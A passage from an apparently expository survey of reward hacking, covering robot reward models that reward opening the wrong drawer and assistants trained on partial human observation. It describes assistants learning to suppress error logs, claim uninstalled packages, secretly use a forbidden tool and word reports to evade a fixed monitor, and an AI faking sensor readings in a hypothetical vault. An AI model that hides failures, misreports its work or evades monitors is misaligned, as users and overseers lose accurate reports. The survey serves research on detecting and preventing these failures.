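| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but their order matches the order of the models' accuracy. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained with it. They conclude that accuracy on a fixed set of videos is a useful guide to how well training will go.

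That accuracy can depend heavily on the videos in the set. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a judge tested on 268 new attempts by one model of robot arm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%. *FailBench* (2026) tested thirteen other judges on 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources, and the best reached 77%. The judges did much better when they could recognise success from large movements of an object, and were close to guessing when success depended on fine physical contact. Judges built to detect failures did worse than general-purpose models.

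If a reward model is bad enough, the failure is obvious to anyone who measures real success. In one example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot trained on a vision-language model's reward had to assemble a nut. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a failure that is harder to notice because real success also rises. It used the reward model Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained on more than a million robot and human videos. Their paper, *Robometer*, criticised a smaller version of RoboReward for giving top scores to robots that picked up the wrong object. On a real robot, policies trained with Robometer reached 85% success at one task, compared with 55% for policies trained with RoboReward.

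Luo and colleagues instructed a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The drawer above it was already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer moves more than 20 mm further out. Robometer receives eight frames of the attempt and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded. It doesn't receive the simulator's record of what happened.

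After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it with different rewards, for 5,040 attempts each, and tested every copy on the same 512 starting conditions.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
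| Robometer's probability of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| How far the middle drawer really opened | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last increase, 1.6 points, is well within the margin of error, so training on the true outcome raised only the success rate. All five copies trained on Robometer's probability of success opened the wrong drawer more often than before, as did three more copies in a repeat of the experiment.

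The effect carried over to a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials with the original policy, 120 with three policies trained on Robometer and 120 with three trained on the true outcome, all without further training. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the true-outcome policies in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true outcome.

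Robometer's scores depend on whether the instruction is to open a drawer, but depend little on which drawer. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with an instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.60. With an instruction to pick up a cup, every kind of attempt scored below 0.02. RoboReward-8B also failed the top-drawer test.

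Liang and colleagues trained Robometer to give no credit for doing a different task from the one in the instruction. Presumably the two tasks usually differed by more than which of two similar objects was involved. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples of the same action performed on another object in the scene.

### Why a failure can grow along with success

On average, Robometer gave opening the wrong drawer a slightly lower score than success, so it is not obvious why training should make that failure more common. Luo and colleagues explain it with a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. If the initial policy makes an attempt τ with probability π₀(τ), and the attempt scores r(τ), the best policy under the penalty makes it with probability

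$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

The number β is the weight of the penalty, so a larger 1/β means stronger optimisation. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if it scores no higher than success.

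Suppose a policy succeeds in 20% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 15% and achieves nothing in the other 65%. The scores are 0.7 for success, 0.6 for the wrong drawer and 0.1 for achieving nothing, which gives an average of 0.295. With 1/β = 2, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The factors are e^1.4 ≈ 4.06 for success, e^1.2 ≈ 3.32 for the wrong drawer and e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 for achieving nothing.
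2. Multiplying them by the original shares gives 0.811, 0.498 and 0.794, which add up to 2.103.
3. Dividing by that total gives new shares of 39%, 24% and 38%.

The success rate has nearly doubled and the wrong-drawer rate has risen from 15% to 24%, with both increases coming from a drop in attempts that achieved nothing. The table also covers stronger optimisation and the case where the scores for success and the wrong drawer are swapped.

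| Strength, 1/β | Success | Wrong drawer | Success, scores swapped | Wrong drawer, scores swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 24% | 32% | 29% |
| 5 | 62% | 28% | 40% | 49% |
| 20 | 91% | 9% | 15% | 85% |

With the original scores, choosing the wrong drawer becomes less common again once the average score passes 0.6, because it then scores below average. With the scores swapped, it becomes the dominant behavior and the success rate eventually collapses. The success rate rises at first in both cases, so a designer who watches only that rate can't tell the two cases apart early in training.

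The real scores resemble the first case. Before training, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 across all attempts. Training on Robometer raised the overall average by about 0.14, to roughly 0.46, so opening the wrong drawer still scored well above average.

In a second study, which began from a policy with some earlier training on learned rewards, Luo and colleagues could also track individual starting conditions. Across five copies, 302 attempts that had achieved neither outcome became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and only 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

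The collapse also occurred in experiments where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each of which led to different movements. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. In another, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53, while successes fell from 10 to 4. However, across both tasks and two reward models in this simpler set-up, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of 20 runs.

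The formula is approximate because it accounts only for changes in how often the policy does things it already did, while real training also produces new behaviour. When Luo and colleagues applied it to the drawer policy's original attempts, it predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points. The measured rise over all eight copies was 10.2 points.

### A prediction made in advance

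The rule uses only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it before training. In their second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy mostly chose between the cubes by position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the right one. The relevant comparison was therefore between those two outcomes, not between stacking the decoy and all attempts.

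Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make the policy stack the decoy more often if a nearly red decoy was in the second position, but not if the two cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase if the correct cube stayed in the first position but training used both nearly red and blue decoys. Robometer scored the blue decoy much lower, and the policy chose the same position for both colours, so choosing the correct cube's position scored higher on average.

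| Right cube's position | Decoy | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nearly red | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | nearly red | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | nearly red or blue | no increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the two cases without an increase, training with Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%, so the same reward model was very useful or very harmful depending on where the cubes were.

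A designer who uses the rule has to know which attempts can replace which. In the second placement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 before training, while all attempts averaged 0.34. A designer who compared those two averages would have predicted more decoy stacks, but decoy stacks disappeared. Luo and colleagues made their predictions for stacking before training, so they didn't choose the comparison to fit the result. They applied the rule to full training in nine studies, and all nine came out as it predicted, although they made two of those predictions afterwards.

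### How a good average hides the error

Designers usually check whether a reward model separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing. On the drawer policy's attempts before training, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 overall, but only 0.539, barely better than guessing, when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

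The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each one is. There were 424 failures, of which 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 did not. Robometer's AUROC against the 352 was 0.914, so the total is

$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures tended to score higher than successes and made up 13 of the 16 top-scoring attempts, but the overall AUROC was 0.813.

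This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that more accurate reward models lead to more success. Success also rose in the drawer experiments. But a reward model's measured accuracy, like a verifier's error rate, mostly reflects the failures that are common before training.

Luo and colleagues suggest running the policy before training and checking how the reward model scores each kind of failure. This takes one round of 120 to 512 attempts, far fewer than the 5,040 in a training run, and people can label the outcomes from video if there is no simulator. The check worked on their real robot, where the original policy's wrong-object failures scored 0.59, while all its attempts averaged 0.10. It covers only failures that somebody has thought to label. Labellers who watched through the same camera as the reward model would mistake a hand hovering in front of an object for a success.

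### Putting the other drawers back

If a reward model fails the check, optimising more gently only slows the increase in wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score that an attempt would get under an instruction naming the wrong drawer, but this made matters worse because the drawer's name had so little effect on Robometer's scores.

Their successful repair changes the frames Robometer receives. After each attempt, the simulator goes back to each of the eight frames, moves every object not named in the instruction back to where it started, and draws the frame again. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show an arm in front of a drawer that hasn't moved. On the drawer policy's original attempts, the average score for opening the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts, while the score for success stayed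 at 0.61.

Training on the redrawn frames raised success at the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same changes as those from training on the true outcome. In the stacking case where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Redrawing the frames without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the resetting.

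A simpler rule, which gives no reward if any unnamed object moves more than 1 mm, failed. Of the original policy's 88 successes, 85 had also nudged another drawer. Training on this rule reduced the number of successes to 25.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore past states, so it can't be used to train directly on a real robot. It also needs a list of the objects that the instruction names, which is easy to write for one drawer and harder for an instruction such as "clear the table". Because the repair erases any movement of the other objects, knocking them over doesn't directly lower the robot's score. It corrects only scores that come from moving the wrong thing. The hovering hand of 2017 had to move only itself, so its frames would look the same after the reset.

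Another option is to train a separate judge on attempts labelled with their true outcomes. In the second drawer study, training a policy with such a judge raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The judge had learned from 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, including some by policies trained with earlier learned rewards. On a real robot, people would have to label the attempts.

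### Which sensors reveal a false success

A robot's joint sensors might detect a failure that the camera misses. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) tested how much these sensors help detect false successes, which are failed attempts that the robot records as successful. False successes are a particular problem in imitation learning because they enter the training data as examples to copy.

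Bedi simulated a two-armed robot on two tasks, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. A fixed program controlled the arms. Bedi made some attempts fail by slightly shifting and turning the objects and varying their friction. The robot recorded successes using a simple check based on joint data, and Bedi kept 500 recorded successes for each task. Of these, 47.6% of the cube attempts and 31.8% of the peg attempts had actually failed.

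Bedi then trained two detectors to find these failures. One used 39 measurements of how fast the arm's joints had moved. The other used only the position and apparent size of the object in the final camera image.

| Task | False successes caught from joint data | False successes caught from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | 65% | 94% |

Bedi warns against taking the figures for joint data at face value. Many of the failed cube attempts changed the weight on the arm, so they were ordinary failures that a loose check had missed. The differences in joint speed were also only around one part in a thousand, and the simulated sensors had no noise. Noise in real sensors would probably hide differences that small. In the peg task, the program steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's movements contained information about the peg that they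 might not have contained with another controller.

The image detector also had easy conditions, because it could pick out the object by its colour in a clean simulated picture. *FailBench* found that judging contact from real video is much harder. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines images with joint data. It uses the joint data to find where one movement ends and the next begins, then gives a vision-language model the images and a written description of what the joints did.

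Bedi's detectors also evaluated attempts by a program that had not been trained to satisfy them. If a designer used the image detector as a reward, a policy could earn the reward by moving the peg to the right place in the picture, even if the peg was not in the socket.

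## Assistants judged by people who see only part of their work

A person who doubts a video of a robot can walk over and look in the socket. It is harder to check an AI assistant that has run several hundred commands on a remote computer, because the person may have only a log, and the assistant's commands can affect what the log shows. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the effects of training in this situation. In their model, the assistant sees the full state, but the person whose judgement becomes the reward sees only part of it.

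### Learning from comparisons

Nobody knows how to write down a reward for being a good assistant, so designers usually learn one from human comparisons, as in the training of the simulated robot hand. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and companies use it widely to fine-tune chat assistants. If G(s) is the return of attempt s, meaning the total intended reward over all its steps, the usual assumption is that the person prefers s to s′ with probability

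$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(s)-G(s'))}}.$$

The number β measures how consistent the person is. With β = 1, the person chooses an attempt that is one point better 73% of the time, and one that is four points better 98% of the time. The formula can also be used to calculate differences in return from how often people choose each attempt. If people see everything, enough comparisons therefore determine G up to a constant, which is sufficient for training.

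A person who sees only part of each attempt can't compare returns directly. Lang and colleagues assume that the person forms a belief about what happened, averages the return over that belief, and compares these averages, called apparent returns (G_obs). If each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF maximises the apparent return. So does direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

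### What a silent log looks like

In the main example, a user asks an assistant to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Once the drivers are installed, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it while discarding any error messages. A successful installation leaves a success message whether or not errors are discarded.

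The assistant earns 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 points for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails and a further r points if it hides the failure, because the user would rather know. Lang and colleagues set r to 1 in their main experiments.

If the log shows that the drivers were installed and nothing after that, the assistant either stopped there (a return of 1) or hid a later failure (a return of −5). If the user thinks these are equally likely, the apparent return is −2, while a failure the user can see has a return of −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes the assistant look two points better but leaves the user one point worse off.

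The table gives average returns for two levels of suspicion, where suspicion is the probability the user assigns to a hidden failure when the log is silent.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Behaviour after installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return, suspicion 0.5 | Apparent return, suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 0.5 | Try with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
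| 0.5 | Try and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 0.1 | Try with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | Try and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best behaviour is to attempt the installation with normal logging. A user with a suspicion of 0.9 teaches the assistant to do this, but a user with a suspicion of 0.5 teaches it to hide errors. The learned behaviour changes at a suspicion of 5/(5 + r), which is 5/6 here. Lang and colleagues varied r and the suspicion in simulated training, and the assistant's behaviour changed exactly at the predicted threshold.

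When CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but it won't learn to do so however suspicious the user is. Stopping always leaves a silent log. Trying to install CUDA with errors hidden leaves either the same silent log or a success message, so it always looks better to the user. If the user is very suspicious, the assistant instead learns to try with errors visible, which shows that it isn't hiding anything, even though the installation will probably fail.

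This assumes that the user's suspicion doesn't depend on what the assistant actually does. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if the user knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because the true and apparent averages would then be equal, but they call this case unrealistic. Still, a user who eventually discovered the hidden errors would presumably become more suspicious, and further training might then undo the habit, at least where CUDA was worth trying.

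### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors. The overestimation error of an attempt is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return falls short of the true return, or zero if it doesn't. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under policy π, and J_obs(π) and J(π) are the policy's average apparent and true returns.

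- A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the person overestimates it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J. The person underestimates it less, but it achieves less.

The paper illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could describe the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next. If the student spends the full hour describing the work, the advisor learns more about it, but the student gets less out of the meeting.

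The theorem compares the policy that looks best, π_obs, with the truly best policy, π*. Suppose observations are deterministic, π_obs is not truly best, and π* does not look best. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. No attempt has both errors at once, so the overestimation error minus the underestimation error always equals the apparent return minus the true return. Averaging this over each policy and subtracting gives

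$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{obs}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{obs})\big] = \big[J_{obs}(\pi_{obs}) - J_{obs}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{obs})\big].$$

Both brackets on the right are positive, because π_obs looks better than π* but π* is actually better. At least one bracket on the left must therefore be positive. The policy shows deceptive inflation if the first is positive and overjustification if the second is.

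The CUDA figures confirm this. With a 0.5 chance of success and a suspicion of 0.5, hiding errors looks 1 point better than normal logging but is actually 0.5 points worse. The sum, 1.5, is the average overestimation that hiding creates. With a 0.1 chance of success and a suspicion of 0.9, the attempt in full view looks 1.9 points better than stopping but is actually 3.5 points worse. The sum, 5.4, is how much the user would have underestimated an assistant that stopped.

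Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality: a worse policy can look best only if errors of judgement shift in its favour by at least as much as the true return it gives up. In this form, the result is close to an accounting identity. The theorem sorts failures into types but doesn't predict how common or large they are. "Deceptive" is a strong word for the first type, since the definition requires no intention to mislead.

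The second label is also imprecise, as another example from the paper shows. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally produces no message, and a failed one produces an error. The assistant can also request a long, detailed log, which the user dislikes. Installing NumPy earns 5 points, a failed installation loses 1, and the long log takes 1 point off a success. The installation works half the time. In the table, the trusting user assigns a probability of 0.9 to success when no message appears, and the sceptical user assigns 0.1.

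| Behaviour after installing Python | True gain | Apparent gain, trusting user | Apparent gain, sceptical user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy with normal logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting user teaches the assistant to skip NumPy and take credit for installing it. A sceptical user teaches it to produce the long log, which is overjustification in the intended sense. Skipping NumPy also meets the formal definition of overjustification, even though the assistant has told the user nothing and given up nothing to look good. This is because the trusting user slightly underestimates how well the assistant does when it installs NumPy quietly, but doesn't underestimate an assistant that skips it.

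Checking whether a policy is better or worse than it looks is also not a reliable way to judge it. Suppose an assistant has four options, worth 10, −20, 8 and 6. The user can't tell the first two apart, or the last two, and thinks each member of a pair is equally likely. The first pair then looks worth −5 and the second pair 7. If the assistant sometimes ends up with the option worth −20 when it chooses the one worth 6, training settles on the option worth 8. The user underestimates that option by one point, but the option worth 10 is still better.

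Cleverer feedback doesn't always solve the problem. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant can aim for outcome a, b or c. Outcome c is the best, but it looks the same as b to the person giving feedback, and aiming for it sometimes produces a instead. Whatever feedback the person gives, the learned reward scores b and c equally. If that score is higher than a's, the assistant aims for b, because aiming for c risks producing a. If it is lower, the assistant aims for a.

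### Correcting for what the person believes

Standard RLHF treats every choice as if the person had seen everything. If the designer knew what the person believes after seeing each possible log, they could do better by looking for a return function whose average over those beliefs explains the person's choices.

Let **B** be the table of the person's beliefs, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each sequence of states. Lang and colleagues prove that the person's comparisons determine the true return up to a constant exactly when zero is the only function G′ that meets two conditions. The first is that **B**G′ = 0, which means that G′ averages to zero whatever the person observes. The second is that G′ is the total of some reward attached to individual states. They call the set of functions that meet both conditions the ambiguity. Adding any of these functions to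 the true return changes none of the person's choices.

The CUDA example is still partly ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether logging is normal or errors are switched off, so the user's choices depend only on a weighted average of the values of those two outcomes. If the user finds both explanations equally likely, the true values of 10 and 10 fit the choices no better than 0 for normal logging and 20 for hiding errors. With the second pair of values and an even chance of success, hiding errors would have an expected return of 8 and normal logging −1.5. An assistant could therefore learn to hide errors even if its designer had a perfect model of the user.

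The NumPy example has none, because the user can recognise enough other outcomes. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, failing straight away is worth −1, and installing Python and then failing is worth 0. A failure is then 1 point worse than stopping, so installing Python and then stopping must be worth 1. The sceptical user's average for a silent log is 1.5, which is 0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 times the value of a quiet success, so a quiet success must be worth 6, which is correct. This calculation assumes that each state has the same value wherever it occurs.

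Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated user. They fitted a reward to the user's exact choice probabilities, computed the best policy for that reward, and repeated each training run ten times.

| Task | Chance of success | User's guess about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with beliefs modelled | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | hidden failure, 0.5 | hides errors | hides errors | normal logging |
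| CUDA | 0.1 | hidden failure, 0.9 | tries in full view | stops | stops |
| NumPy | 0.5 | quiet success, 0.9 | stops | normal logging | normal logging |
| NumPy | 0.5 | quiet success, 0.1 | long log | normal logging | normal logging |

The method's three successes out of four slightly overstate how well it works. The theory predicts ambiguity in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. They also give an example in which some of the return functions that fit the choices lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

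If there is no ambiguity, the designer's model of the user doesn't have to be perfect. Small errors in **B** cause only small errors in the learned return, and Lang and colleagues derive a bound on the latter. But the bound grows as the problem gets closer to being ambiguous, so the errors in **B** may have to be very small to keep the learned return accurate.

### Beliefs about features

No real user has a probability for every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security hole. The return is the sum of the features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. A person scores an attempt by the features they believe it has. The designer can then attribute the score to what the person thought had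 happened, so approval of the hovering robot hand of 2017 would have counted as approval of grasping.

In one example, a code reviewer sees the whole of each program but misses a vulnerability in one of them. If that is the only vulnerable program in the set, the reviewer's scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities would fit the scores as well as the true one.

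The remedy is to add a program whose vulnerability the reviewer does notice. Suppose the reviewer gives 2 points to the program with the missed vulnerability, believing it is valid and has no vulnerability, and −5 to a valid program with a vulnerability they notice. A vulnerability then has a weight of −7, so a designer who knows what the reviewer missed can correct the first score from 2 to −5, even though the reviewer still hasn't noticed the problem. In general, the return is fully determined if the true features of every possible attempt can be written as a weighted sum of the feature lists that the reviewer believed to be correct.

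The designer still has to know what the reviewer missed. Lang and Forré relax this demanding requirement with a covering model, a richer model that can reproduce every combination of true returns and scores that the correct model allows. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, it gives the right answer even if the designer never learns the correct model. But a richer model tends to leave more ambiguity, so it may need feedback on a wider range of attempts. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal features of large AI models but haven't tried it.

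In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared several measures of deception in conversation and found that one, belief misalignment, came closest to people's ratings. They then used reinforcement learning to reduce deception. Li and colleagues doubt that hand-specified models of belief will carry over to open-ended work, and propose giving a second model the full record.

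Their experiments also show that this pressure is strong. They trained small language models to answer questions by searching, rewarded them only for the outcome, and gave them access to a forbidden tool that supplied the answers. The models almost never used the tool before training. Afterwards they used it almost every time, and sometimes presented the result as an ordinary search.

To counter deception, Li and colleagues use a monitor that reads everything the agent did and cites evidence of any deception. A separate verifier checks the citation before the agent loses any reward. When the monitor stayed fixed during training, agents often found wording that got past it, and deception rose again after falling. When the monitor was trained alongside the agent, use of the forbidden tool dropped to almost nothing. This method doesn't require modeling anyone's beliefs, but it needs a complete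 record of the agent's actions and a verifier that is usually right.

### When hiding something helps

An assistant trained on apparent return hides things because it is maximising the wrong quantity. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant with exactly the right objective would ever hide things too.

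An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who share one reward function. Only the person knows the function, so the assistant has to learn it from what the person does. In the partially observable version, each player sees only part of the world. The assistant's objective is for the person to get high true reward, and the person's approval has no value in itself.

Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and on immediate reward but give the person a strictly more informative signal. One signal is at least as informative as another if somebody could produce the second from the first, by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the state. If a person relied on the cleaning robot's sensor, covering the lens would count as interference. The alternative is to wait, which leaves the room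 just as dirty but gives the person a real reading, and anyone could turn that reading into a constant "clean".

In the simplest case, sharing the user's goal gives the assistant a reason to be open. Suppose logging is off, a CUDA installation works half the time, and the user must decide whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, the user's best choice is not to run it, which scores 0. With a log, the user runs it only when it will work and scores 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging back on, errors included. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant sees nothing that the person doesn't, they can always do as well as possible without the assistant interfering with what the person sees.

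They find three situations in which interference can pay.

**The assistant knows something it cannot tell the user.** A user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. The assistant can see which ones are compatible with the user's other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. It removes the incompatible versions, so any version the user picks will work. If one of four available versions is compatible, a user picking at random from the full list would succeed only one time in four.

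This reason disappears if the assistant can send messages freely, since it can show the full list and say which version to choose. Emmons and colleagues add that real messages take time to read and that people can misunderstand them. If the user knows the assistant's rule for removing entries, the rule as a whole doesn't withhold information, although each deletion does. This is because nobody could produce the shortened list from the full one without knowing which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues also prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's rule as a whole withholds no information. Intuitively, extra information does no harm to someone who responds perfectly, because they can ignore it.

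**The assistant needs to learn what the person wants.** A user is choosing between two computers built around ordinary processors, one from AMD and one from Intel, and slightly prefers one brand. This choice is worth 1 point. The assistant will later choose a machine for the user, and 10 points will then depend on whether it knows if the user prefers graphics processors. It can't learn this from the user's present choice if it shows both machines honestly, but it can if it makes one look like a graphics machine. Guessing would earn 5 points on average later if both preferences were equally likely, so the trick gains 5 points and risks at most 1.

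The user could instead signal the preference through the choice of brand, but only if the user and the assistant had agreed on a code beforehand, which is implausible. The reason disappears if the two can send each other messages. Emmons and colleagues point out that an assistant that relied on asking the user would have to ask constantly if it had many decisions to make.

**The person makes mistakes.** A user chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. The user chooses by the same formula as in RLHF, with β = 1.

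With the summary, the user compares an expected value of 4 with 0, chooses wrongly 1.8% of the time, and gets 3.928 on average. With the manual page, the user almost never chooses wrongly when the better setting is worth 7, but does so 27% of the time when it is worth 1, and gets 3.862 on average. The assistant should therefore show the summary, even though neither the assistant nor the user has private information.

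This reason disappears if the user is perfectly consistent, because such a user would always choose correctly with either page. Oddly, it also disappears if the user is erratic enough. At β = 0.5, the manual page averages 3.71 and the summary 3.52. This is therefore the least convincing of the three reasons. In the formula, errors depend only on the difference in value between the options. This leaves out the length of the manual page, which is the natural reason to prefer a summary.

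Emmons and colleagues also simulated the harm from hiding too much. A person picks one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for two of them and can hide products. The extreme cases can be calculated exactly. A person who picks at random averages 1.00 with nothing hidden and 1.21 if the assistant hides all but the most promising product. A person who always picks the highest visible number averages 1.33 with nothing hidden, 1.35 with one product hidden and 1.21 with four hidden. In the simulations, hiding products only did harm when the assistant had no private information, and hiding helped more as the assistant knew more.

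### Telling the motives apart

The assistant that deletes incompatible versions and the one that discards error messages both remove lines from what the user sees. Deleting the versions raises the user's true return, while discarding the error messages raises only the apparent return. Someone who knows only that an assistant removed information therefore can't infer its aim.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for similar reasons. A person who knows the assistant's policy can account for the interference and keep well-calibrated, though less certain, beliefs. But few users know their assistant's policy. A user who believed the fake graphics machine was real would be wrong about what was on offer, even if the assistant had good reasons.

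A partial test, which follows from the conditions above, is to give the assistant an easy way to explain itself and ask questions. This removes the first two reasons for interference. An assistant that hides failures to win approval would probably keep hiding them, because it gains nothing from being able to report them honestly. The test isn't conclusive, because the theorems guarantee only that some best strategy avoids interference. An assistant that keeps shortening lists may be following another strategy that is equally good, or its user may choose better from a summary.

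Showing the user more does not prove that an assistant has good aims either. In the NumPy example, the assistant that produces the long log shows the user more than the best assistant would, because it was trained on the wrong return. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose when they have withheld something and let the user override that choice. The user could then open the full list of versions and check whether the missing ones were incompatible.

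## Detecting faked measurements with several sensors

A user who suspects that a log is incomplete can check something else, such as whether the program runs. Designers give a machine several sensors for the same reason. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the sensors can all be wrong at once.

### Errors that share a cause

Suppose three sensors monitor a diamond. Each always reports "present" while the diamond is there, and still reports "present" after 5% of thefts. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong after 0.05³ of thefts, or one in 8,000.

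Now suppose 1% of thefts include one act that fools all three sensors, such as leaving a convincing fake. Such an act is 80 times as likely as all three sensors making separate errors by chance.

| Sensors | All wrong after a theft, independent errors only | All wrong after a theft, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.00% |

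With three sensors, the common cause accounts for nearly 99% of the thefts that go unnoticed. A fourth sensor that the same act fools would catch almost none of these thefts. The common cause is also hard to detect by testing the sensors one at a time, because it raises each sensor's error rate only from 5% to 5.95%.

The 1% is only a starting point if an agent chooses its actions based on what the sensors will report. If the agent earns its reward when all the sensors report "present", it will prefer a fake that always produces that report to guarding that sometimes fails, just as the cleaning robot covers its lens.

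### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video people would judge to look good. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might keep the diamond safe, or it might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place.

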